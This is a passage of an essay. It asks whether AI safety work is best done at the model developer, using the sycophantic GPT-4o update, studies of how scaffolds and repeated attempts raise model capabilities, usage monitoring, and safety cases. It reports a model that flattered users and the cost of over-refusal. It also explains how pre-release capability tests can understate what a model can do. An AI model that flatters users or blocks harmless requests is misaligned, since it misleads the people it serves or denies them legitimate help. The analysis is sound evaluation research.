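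OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. The company was therefore checking the update partly with the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the fault, and a model that had learned to win approval was likely to get good ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company removed much of the harmful effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also links the reversal to users' complaints.

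At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer people probably encountered the flattering version, since it was available for less than a week and not everyone uses ChatGPT every day. Even so, few deployers could have spread a mistake so widely, and none could have withdrawn it from so many conversations within about a day of deciding to.

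Defenders can fairly point to the speed of the repair. Critics can point out that OpenAI recognised the fault only once people were using the model, and that the harm depended on what they used it for. Excessive support for a plan to stop taking medication could do far more damage than excessive praise for a poem. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, but accepted that its tests would never catch everything and that some problems would first appear in real use.

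The ChatGPT case is weaker evidence about reuse than it seems, because it mainly concerns a single product. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, describes the model in ChatGPT as a custom version of GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say in its longer account whether products that other companies had built on GPT-4o also became more flattering. The case shows how quickly one company can change its own service for all its users, which is only part of the reuse premise.

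Excessive caution spreads as easily as flattery does. Suppose 500 million people each make ten requests a week, and a new safety measure causes the model to refuse one harmless request in every thousand. The model would then wrongly refuse 5 million requests a week. If each refusal wasted a minute, people would lose about 83,000 hours, and some would lose something more important, such as an answer about a drug interaction. A deployer can choose a level of caution that suits its own users, but a developer has to choose one that serves both chemistry teachers and curious children, unless it lets deployers adjust it. OpenAI made a similar point about personality when it said that a single default couldn't capture every preference.

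### What downstream products do not inherit

OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Deployers also write system prompts, so they too can shift the model's behaviour from the starting point set by its weights. A tutoring company might tell the model to challenge its pupils. A companion app might ask for constant warmth and agreement, and bring back much of what OpenAI had just removed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which chatbots scored differently on measures of social bias depending on the persona they adopted.

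Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the model itself by adjusting its weights. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may want only better summaries, but the training adjusts the same numbers that hold the developer's protections and may weaken them by accident. Someone else could use fine-tuning to remove the protections on purpose. In both cases, the developer tested the model before it was changed, so the safety results may no longer apply.

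A developer that has trained and tested a model's refusals mainly in English can't assume they work equally well in Yoruba. The defaults that applications inherit from a model can also cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues mention an argument that BERT judged similarity in an Anglocentric way, which could do harm in some settings where people applied it.

Whether a fix to a model reaches the products built on it depends on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) explains that a developer keeps control of a hosted model, which other companies reach through an application programming interface (API), and can go on improving it. Someone who downloads a model needs no further contact with the developer, so the developer can't make them replace their copy with a corrected one.

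Hosting a model lets its developer fix every product built on it, but can also stop customers from making their own fixes. Küspert and colleagues note that API customers may face limits on how far they can evaluate or retrain a model, whereas those with a downloaded copy can examine and change it directly. A company may also choose to stay on an older hosted version so that its product doesn't change unexpectedly. It then misses later fixes, but it also avoids updates like the one that made a model flatter its users.

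Safeguards that the developer runs outside the weights reach a different set of products. A new filter on the developer's servers can protect customers who use an old or fine-tuned version hosted there, because their requests still pass through those servers.

| How a product gets its model | A fix to the weights | A new filter on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the latest hosted version | Arrives with the update | Can arrive at once |
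| Stays on an older hosted version | Arrives when the deployer switches | Can arrive at once |
| Uses a fine-tuned hosted version | Arrives when someone fine-tunes the new model | Can arrive at once |
| Runs a downloaded copy | Arrives if the holder replaces the copy | Does not arrive |

Even with these gaps, the $5 million fix in the earlier example can remove more harm per dollar than the downstream fix. Suppose only 6,000 of the 10,000 organisations receive it. If it can affect all the harm in those 6,000, it removes 18% of the total instead of 30%. That is 3.6 percentage points per $1 million, twelve times the figure for the downstream fix, although the downstream fix now removes more harm overall.

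But this calculation assumes that people won't switch products to avoid the fix. That's reasonable for honest errors such as bad medical advice, which users don't seek out. Someone planning an attack, however, may look for a model without the fix. If any of the 4,000 organisations without it offers a product that anyone can use, or if a capable model is available to download, the attacker can switch to that. A fix that reaches 60% of products might then prevent far less than 60% of the misuse it was designed to stop.

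## Are dangerous abilities fixed in training or unlocked afterwards?

An attacker who finds a product without the fix can still use it only for what the underlying model can do. The defenders' second premise is that training, which the developer controls, sets this limit. If so, the developer can find out before release what the model can do and make one decision that covers every later use.

People keep getting more out of a model after its developer has finished training it. They connect it to a search engine, write software that makes it check its own work, or let it attempt the same task fifty times. Testing only the bare model would miss these gains. Researchers have measured how large the gains are compared with what training contributes, and their results look very inconsistent.

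### Measuring additions in units of training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was probably the first systematic attempt to compare these gains. They are hard to compare directly because one addition may raise scores in mathematics and another in factual recall, and five points on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may be harder to get than five points on another. So Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the amount of extra training that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

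The compute-equivalent gain from an addition, such as a calculator, is C′/C. Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the estimated training computation that a similar model without the calculator would need to match the first model's score with it. If matching that score would take five times the training computation, the gain is 5.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
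|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding that lets it delegate to copies of itself and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

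Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as increasing training computation more than 5 times, and many as much as increasing it more than 20 times. The one-time cost was typically below 1% of the original training cost and sometimes below 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4; 1% of that would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. A great many organisations could therefore afford the least expensive additions, even though very few can afford to train a leading model with five times the computation.

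These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results. Often they could show only that a small model with an addition beat a larger one without it, which gives a minimum for the gain. They don't have much confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, because more training tends to help with everything, while a calculator mostly helps with sums. One of the largest gains in their survey, over 3,900, was for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, but the same training brought no gain on many other language tasks.

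Some of Davidson and colleagues' findings support the defenders. Many additions work only when a model is large enough, so what people can add later depends partly on how much training came before. Davidson and colleagues also use "post-training" to mean anything after pre-training, including the instruction training of InstructGPT and other work that a developer would normally do before release. Only the remaining methods cast doubt on the premise. Almost anyone who can use the model can apply prompts, tools, scaffolding and repeated attempts, and people who have its weights can fine-tune it.

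### Same model, different scaffold

By 2026, the argument had moved mainly to scaffolding, which many researchers call a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the result more than the model does. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The minimal scaffold couldn't retry a failed step or condense the growing record of the work. The full scaffold checked each step, detected when the model was repeating itself, and could return to an earlier state.

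| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one, whereas models using the same scaffold were never more than 5 points apart. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, as changing the model. They also compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the order of the models reversed in six of the nine comparisons. However, three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200.

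GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is a more dramatic example. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The same model got 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought Astra was far from mastering the puzzles.

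Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired a widely used coding benchmark, then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for differences between models and only 0.3% for differences between scaffolds.

### Why the studies disagree

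Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Zhang and colleagues compared average scores, while Dan and colleagues analysed single attempts, each of which either succeeded or failed. The outcome of a single attempt depends heavily on the task, and 65% of the variance was variation between runs that the model, the scaffold and the task's general difficulty did not explain. A factor can therefore matter and still explain little of the variance. The model explained only 2.7%, even though models clearly differ in ability.

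It is fairer to compare the studies by doing the same calculation for both, using each model's average score in each scaffold. The scaffold then accounts for about 88% of the variance and the model for 3% in the data from Zhang and colleagues, compared with about 9% and 80% in the data from Dan and colleagues. The rest, around a tenth in each case, comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. The scaffold's share is therefore much larger than 0.3% suggests, but the two studies still give opposite results.

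The choice of models explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three that were close together on a leaderboard, so switching between them could make little difference. Dan and colleagues used two strong models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and a clearly weaker one, Inkling. The scaffolds also differed, as one group left most of the features that help a model out of its minimal scaffold, while the other used three scaffolds that programmers could actually choose between.

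How much a scaffold helps also depends on the tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the repaired benchmark with every scaffold, so a better one could improve their scores very little. The 51 hardest tasks left more room for improvement. Inkling solved 21 of them with its worst scaffold and 32 with its best, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 with every scaffold.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, show that whether the model or the scaffold matters more can depend on which models are included. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the fit between the two for another 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. In one group of tasks that involved finding facts in long patient histories,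 the scaffold accounted for 0.64 times as much variance as the model. When they counted only three of the five models, using the same runs, the ratio rose to 1.45, so the scaffold seemed to matter more than the model.

A broader analysis doesn't settle the matter. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined results from 22 benchmarks. When they pooled nine of these, they found that models and scaffolds were about equally likely to be the larger source of variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated that each of the nine ranks particular combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, but ranks the models themselves with a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, because much of the uncertainty comes from having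 tried so few scaffolds.

How much the scaffold matters therefore has no general answer, and any percentage should come with the models, tasks and scaffolds it covers. For safety, it's more useful to know what scaffolds do when they help. On two groups of tasks that call for a definite answer, Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds differed mainly in how often the model gave one. For the same model, the share of attempts that ended in an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

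The choice of scaffold can seriously mislead a tester. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 24 administrative tasks to do in a web browser, such as resolving an insurer's refusal to pay. The model completed none of them in three rounds in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but completed 26% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A tester who had used only Codex would have concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of work. If the tasks had been steps in a cyberattack, that conclusion could have gone into a safety report.

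### An older model with a better scaffold

These studies mostly compare models of about the same age. A defender of the premise will want to know whether good scaffolding can make last year's model perform as well as this year's. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, includes results that allow a rough check. They come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

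| Tasks solved | Terminus 2 (scaffold) | Codex CLI (scaffold) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (older) | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 54.0% | 62.9% |

Changing the scaffold and changing the model both raise scores a lot, and changing the model helps somewhat more. Switching from Terminus 2 to Codex CLI adds 14.4 points for GPT-5, the older model, and 8.9 for the newer one. Switching to the newer model adds 18.8 points in Terminus 2 and 13.3 in Codex CLI. GPT-5 scores 49.6% in Codex CLI, still below the newer model's 54.0% in Terminus 2. Someone who had only GPT-5 and Terminus 2 could have made up about three quarters of the newer model's 18.8-point lead by switching to Codex CLI.

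I would not put much weight on four numbers from a public leaderboard, where different teams submit results and don't hold everything else constant.

GPT-5.2 might also have done worse in some third scaffold. In the same survey's SWE-bench Verified results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53.6% of the tasks in its best scaffold, slightly more than the 52.8% its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved in its worst. But the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.9% in its worst scaffold, more than either predecessor solved in its best.

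In these results, a good scaffold can close most or all of the gap between one model and the next, but not a gap of two models. That supports the defenders, since whoever trains the next model can still raise abilities beyond what others get from the current one. It also means that some of the next model's abilities may reach the public early, without any further training.

A useful scaffold doesn't have to be elaborate, either. Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code. It solved 77.6% in OpenHands, a far larger system with its own web browser and file editor. A developer can't count on attackers lacking the skill to build a scaffold, especially when good ones are free to download.

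### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The same question came up in a more practical form in 2026, after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as unusually good at finding flaws in software. AISLE, a security company, isolated code containing the kind of flaws Mythos had found from the rest of the program and gave it to small open models. Based on their answers, AISLE claimed that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

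Critics replied that AISLE had shown the models where to look. The objection is strong, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools and so has an interest of its own, pursued the objection with a separate test.

An invented example shows how much easier it is to find a flaw when a model is given only the flawed function. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. If a tester gives it the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms, and someone has to check them all to find the real flaw. A better model that recognises the flaw just as often, but raises a false alarm on only one sound function in 10,000, would raise about one. Both models would score the same on a test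 that uses only flawed code.

AISLE's claim could still be right in some cases. Software can divide a program into pieces, pass each piece to a cheap model, and check the alarms automatically. Where checking is easy, 500 false alarms are only a nuisance. But to show this, a company would have to run its whole system on complete programs without hints and compare it with a stronger model under the same conditions. A test on isolated code supports the narrower claim that some small models can recognise a serious flaw once they are given the right piece of code. That still matters for safety, because an expert attacker may already know roughly where to look, and keeping the strongest model from the public wouldn't deprive that person of much help.

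### Computing spent at use

People can also get more from a model by letting it work longer or try more often. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in 2026 that models get better results when they use more computing power to do a task. Part of the reason is that more attempts make at least one success more likely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

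Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail in the same way every time. The user also has to recognise the successful attempt. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, choosing the best of 100 answers helped a lot only because a second model could judge them. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, while someone working with living cultures may wait weeks to find out whether a set of instructions worked. Repeated attempts should therefore add more to the danger from cyberattacks than from biological attacks.

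Using more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) can also be a sign that a model is stuck. Dan and colleagues found that a model's typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as its typical successful one in the same scaffold. The scaffold also affects how many tokens a model uses per solved task. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, with similar scores.

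A hundredfold increase in running costs would ruin a company that serves millions of people, but an attacker who needs only one success may be able to afford it. Davidson and colleagues point out that a single user's running costs are tiny compared with the cost of pre-training. Safety testers are therefore wrong to assume that an attacker will spend only what an ordinary customer would.

### What a test before release can establish

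The premise that dangerous abilities come from training is easier to defend if it means that training limits what people can draw out of a model, and later work determines how much they do draw out. Abilities aren't fixed when training ends, since GPT-OSS-120B went from completing none of its browser tasks to completing about a quarter of them with no change to its weights. But the evidence doesn't fit the view that the system matters most either, because older models usually stayed behind newer ones even with better scaffolds, and many additions do little for a model that is too small.

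"Training" here has to include fine-tuning by other people, which may extend what a model can do. A search tool can also supply knowledge that the model never learned. The line between training and scaffolding shifts too. Guo and colleagues describe how developers now train models to plan, use tools and check their own work, which scaffolds used to handle.

The defenders' argument still holds where a developer can prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, for example by removing knowledge from its training data. No scaffold can then draw that ability out unless it supplies the missing knowledge. But the defenders can no longer assume that the developer knows how capable the model is on the day of release. Laws based on a model's training computation have the same problem, because that figure stays the same when somebody adds a better scaffold.

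A single test before release, run in one scaffold with one budget, shows only a minimum for what the model can do. Suppose a developer had decided that a score of 45% on Terminal-Bench called for extra safeguards. GPT-5 would have scored below that threshold in Terminus 2, at 35.2%, and above it in Codex CLI, at 49.6%. The developer would have learned more by trying other scaffolds and larger budgets than by running more tasks in Terminus 2, which would only have made the 35.2% figure more precise.

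Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a lower level of ability than people currently consider dangerous. It's hard to say how wide the buffer should be. Among 20 models that Guo and colleagues could compare in at least three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, the median difference between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. That figure covers only existing scaffolds on tasks that weren't dangerous, and nobody can test next year's scaffolds yet.

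A developer that hosts its model can test it again as scaffolds improve, and add safeguards or withdraw it if the results are bad. With an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people about bad results, so the safety buffer has to allow for everything users may add while downloaded copies stay in use.

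## Can anyone assess every setting in which a model is used?

A developer that tries several scaffolds and large budgets can get a fair idea of what its model can do. Whether those abilities hurt anyone depends on where people use the model. The defenders' third premise is that there are far too many settings for anyone to assess each one, and they conclude that the effort should go into the model, which all the settings share. The premise is mostly true, but the conclusion needs more support than it usually gets, because testing the model alone doesn't cover the settings either.

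### Why safety engineers start from the setting

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares work on general-purpose models with ordinary safety engineering. A safety engineer begins with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. She works back to the faults that could cause it, then designs the system so that no single fault can cause the hazard. To do this, she has to know what the system is for and who will be near it. For a self-driving car, she also has to know the road layout, the speed limits and the weather.

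The same humanoid robot needs different protections in different places. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force and take great care over its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they go near it.

Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be used. The car industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors advised on one such part, a flat motor for electric vehicles. A car might have one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Allowing for all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design, even though the motor only turns wheels.

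A general-purpose model can be used in far more settings than a motor can. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model's ability to act on its own might do great harm, produce endless pictures of cats, or help find signs of cancer. They also note that safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while jailbreak attempts can succeed tens of times in a hundred. How alarming that is depends on what the model can reach once somebody has jailbroken it.

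### Half a million settings

Suppose, for illustration, that people use a model in 50 sectors, for 20 tasks in each, in 10 languages, with 10 different sets of tools, and at 5 levels of autonomy, from answering questions to working alone for hours. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 500,000 combinations. An expert who assessed one combination a day, 220 days a year, would need about 2,270 years to assess them all.

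The model would be out of date long before then. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, three months after Claude Opus 4.5, according to the March edition of the Economic Index, in which Anthropic (2026) tracks how people use its models. To assess all 500,000 combinations in three months, a developer would need about 9,100 experts. McDermid and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a count, calling classical safety analysis, which engineers mostly do by hand, "intractable" at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They hope that software, perhaps including general-purpose models themselves, can take over some of the analysis.

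The figure of 500,000 may be far too high, because it assumes that every combination needs its own assessment. If each kind of harm depended on only two features, such as the task and the language, 1,000 well-chosen combinations would include every possible pair at least once. One expert could assess them in about four and a half years, or 18 experts in three months. But some harms need three features. For example, a patient might get an overdose only when the task is medical, the model handles the language badly, and nobody checks the answer. Covering every set of three features takes at least 10,000 combinations, or 45 person-years. Nobody knows how many features usually have to coincide, and the amount of work depends heavily on that number.

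### Is real use concentrated in a few settings?

Critics can reply that assessors need not treat all settings alike if most people use models for a few things. OpenAI's data seem to support this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. Language models sorted the messages without researchers reading them, and nearly 80% fell under three topics: practical guidance, seeking information and writing.

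These topics are much broader than settings, though. Practical guidance includes tutoring, health advice and creative ideas, and a request for help with writing might concern a birthday poem or a letter to a court. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the June 2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, that comes to roughly 50 million a day.

Anthropic uses a finer classification, based on a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. On Claude.ai, its website for individual users, the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. On the API, the top ten tasks' share of traffic rose from 28% in August 2025 to 33% in February 2026. So at least two thirds of use fell outside the top ten in both places. But almost every task in the February data had also appeared in an earlier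 sample, which suggests that the variety is large but limited.

A familiar task can become a new setting when people use a different product for it. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) compared ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median session in Claude Code had a single human prompt. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared. An assessor who approved blog writing in chat would have assumed that a person had a dozen chances to notice a mistake, but many of those chances disappear in Claude Code.

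Even if people used a model mostly for a few common tasks, harm might occur elsewhere. Those tasks are the obvious place to look for errors that affect many people, but someone planning an attack has no reason to choose one of them.

### Watching what people do

A developer that hosts its model can look at the conversations to see how it is used, so it doesn't have to imagine every setting in advance. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group and sorts the groups into broader categories. An analyst can start from a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

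In a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Smaller categories included dream analysis, traffic planning, and requests for Claude to run a fantasy role-playing game. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost about $490.

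Clio can find unexpected uses, whereas tests before release can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. It can also reveal patterns across accounts. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were trying to mass-produce spam for search engines, which would have been hard to recognise from any one conversation.

However, both companies' studies leave out some of the settings that matter most for safety. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business and API customers, which also excluded the products that other companies build on Claude. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education plans, people who said they were under 18, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions make sense in research on ordinary use, but children are especially vulnerable, and the banned accounts probably included some of the worst misuse.

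Rare uses are also hard to find. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that comes from only a few accounts, and a dangerous project may involve only a few people. Random sampling can miss rare uses too. Suppose one ChatGPT message in 10 million is part of something very dangerous. People sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 1,800 a week would be dangerous. A random sample of 1.1 million messages would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

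A developer that knows what it is looking for can run a filter over all its traffic. It can also use samples to find common problems it didn't foresee. Both methods may miss a danger that is rare and unforeseen. Neither works for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the developer never receives the conversations people have with them.

### Dividing the work between sectors

The task looks less hopeless if several organisations share it. If each of the 50 sectors had its own regulator, each regulator would have 10,000 combinations to consider, or 45 person-years of work. Many of those combinations would never occur in practice, and people who know the sector could rule them out quickly.

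McDermid and colleagues favour this kind of division. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would assess AI that plans ships' voyages because the agency already understands ships, but it lacks the legal powers and staff to look at risks elsewhere. A national AI regulator would therefore share knowledge about the models with every sector and watch for failures that affect several sectors at once, such as the booking systems for all forms of transport going down together.

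This would work best for AI that an organisation has put to a definite use. But 73% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash, no hospital has assessed that use. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer here, so it can't pass the assessment on to anyone downstream. McDermid and colleagues would make the national AI regulator responsible for such direct uses, which would give it most of the settings that nobody has defined.

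Sharing the work also requires the sector bodies to do their part, and the EU has already delayed its rules on high-risk uses.

### Three layers of evaluation

Assessors also need methods for studying a model in use. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more of the context. In the paper's example of misinformation, tests at the first layer, capability, measure how often a system produces false statements. The second layer, human interaction, covers whether users are misled, which may depend on how clearly the product labels AI-generated content. The third, systemic impact, covers effects on society as a whole, such as a loss of trust in the news.

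Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, summarised who should test at each layer and which layers the existing tests covered.

| Layer | Who is best placed to test | Share of existing safety tests in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's developer | 85.6% |
| Human interaction | Companies that build applications, and public authorities | 9.1% |
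| Systemic impact | Wider public bodies and other outside groups | 5.3% |

Weidinger and colleagues called capability tests critical but insufficient. The lopsided count doesn't prove that researchers had their priorities wrong, because it doesn't measure how much effort or insight went into each test. Capability tests are also easier to reuse. A developer can run the same questions on each new model, while a study of whether people believe the model's answers needs new participants and may take months. Evaluators therefore have the same incentive as developers to work at the model, where one piece of work can be used many times.

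Later researchers still found little testing in context. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reported a "context gap" in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, because most safety evaluations looked only at the model. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still judged existing methods insufficient for assessing how systems perform in real deployments. The usage studies from OpenAI and Anthropic fill a small part of this gap by showing what people ask for and, in Anthropic's case, how much they delegate, but they seldom show what happened to anyone afterwards.

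### Does the conclusion follow?

Critics can use the defenders' premise, that no one can assess every setting, against them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why a system with one job, such as scoring loan applicants, is easier to evaluate. Its developer trained it for that job, so evaluators know what to measure, can limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and can repeat one another's results. A general-purpose model offers none of these advantages. Wang and colleagues argue that testing the model in isolation cannot reveal concrete harms well enough, because these come from the combination of a model and a use. If there are too many combinations to assess, testing the model alone doesn't solve the problem.

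This is a good objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to improving it, because estimating how well something works on average takes much less evidence than guaranteeing that it works everywhere.

An evaluator who picked 400 of the 500,000 combinations at random and spent a day on each could estimate the share of settings with a serious problem to within about 5 percentage points, in less than two person-years. That precision depends on the sample size and is barely affected by the total number of combinations. A developer could assess the same 400 settings before and after changing its model to learn whether the change had helped overall. The developer would need a realistic list of settings to sample from, and a tool like Clio could supply much of it.

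Suppose the evaluator finds no serious problem in any of the 400 settings. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 0.75% of all settings, or 3,750, could still have one. The evaluator can't tell which ones, and they might include the settings where a mistake would kill somebody.

So the number of settings is a reason for defenders to make general improvements at the model and measure them by sampling, but it doesn't justify trusting a claim that a model is safe wherever people use it. That claim needs an argument that doesn't depend on going through the settings.

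### What a model cannot do anywhere

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a particular context of use. Developers of nuclear plants and aircraft already write them. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Critics, including Nancy Leveson, worry that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

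The definition requires a context, which a general-purpose model seems to lack. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by making the context very broad. In their sketch of a safety case, anyone with a free online account can use the model for whatever they like, so the argument has to hold for everything those people might do.

In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in 10 million per year. Nobody could measure such a small chance by watching the model in use, so the sketch relies on an inability argument, which is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. Experts work out which abilities a catastrophe would require, and the developer presents evidence that the model lacks them.

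If an attack requires designing a new pathogen, and a model can't help with that under any conditions, the attacker's choice among the 500,000 settings doesn't matter, and no one has to assess each setting for that risk. This is the defenders' best answer to the critics' objection, and Wang and colleagues leave some room for it. They would let regulators rely on a model's technical properties where rules about uses are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.

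A safety case based on a model's inability to do something, such as design weapons, covers only harms that require an unusual ability. It doesn't cover phishing, for which a model only needs to write an ordinary email. It also doesn't cover accidents, which often happen because a model lacks an ability, as when it recommends the wrong dose because it is bad at arithmetic.

Proving that a model lacks an ability is also hard. McDermid and colleagues doubt that such an argument can be strong unless people understand what happens inside the model, which they consider unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models. A model may fail a test only because the tester used a poor scaffold. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case therefore includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, as well as some further training. Once improvements exceed that buffer,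 the developer has to write a new safety case, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### When developers can no longer say "it can't"

More often, the argument ends because a developer trains a more capable model. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is "Critical". In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to launch with that label, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

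The August statement was already enough to defeat an inability argument. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the model is dangerous, so a developer can no longer make that argument once it can't rule out an ability, even if nobody has shown that the model has the ability.

About seven months passed between OpenAI's High and Critical designations, less than the one-year buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The comparison is loose because their buffer covers improvements to a single model, while OpenAI's designations concern two different models. The short gap still suggests that developers may have little time to prepare the next argument.

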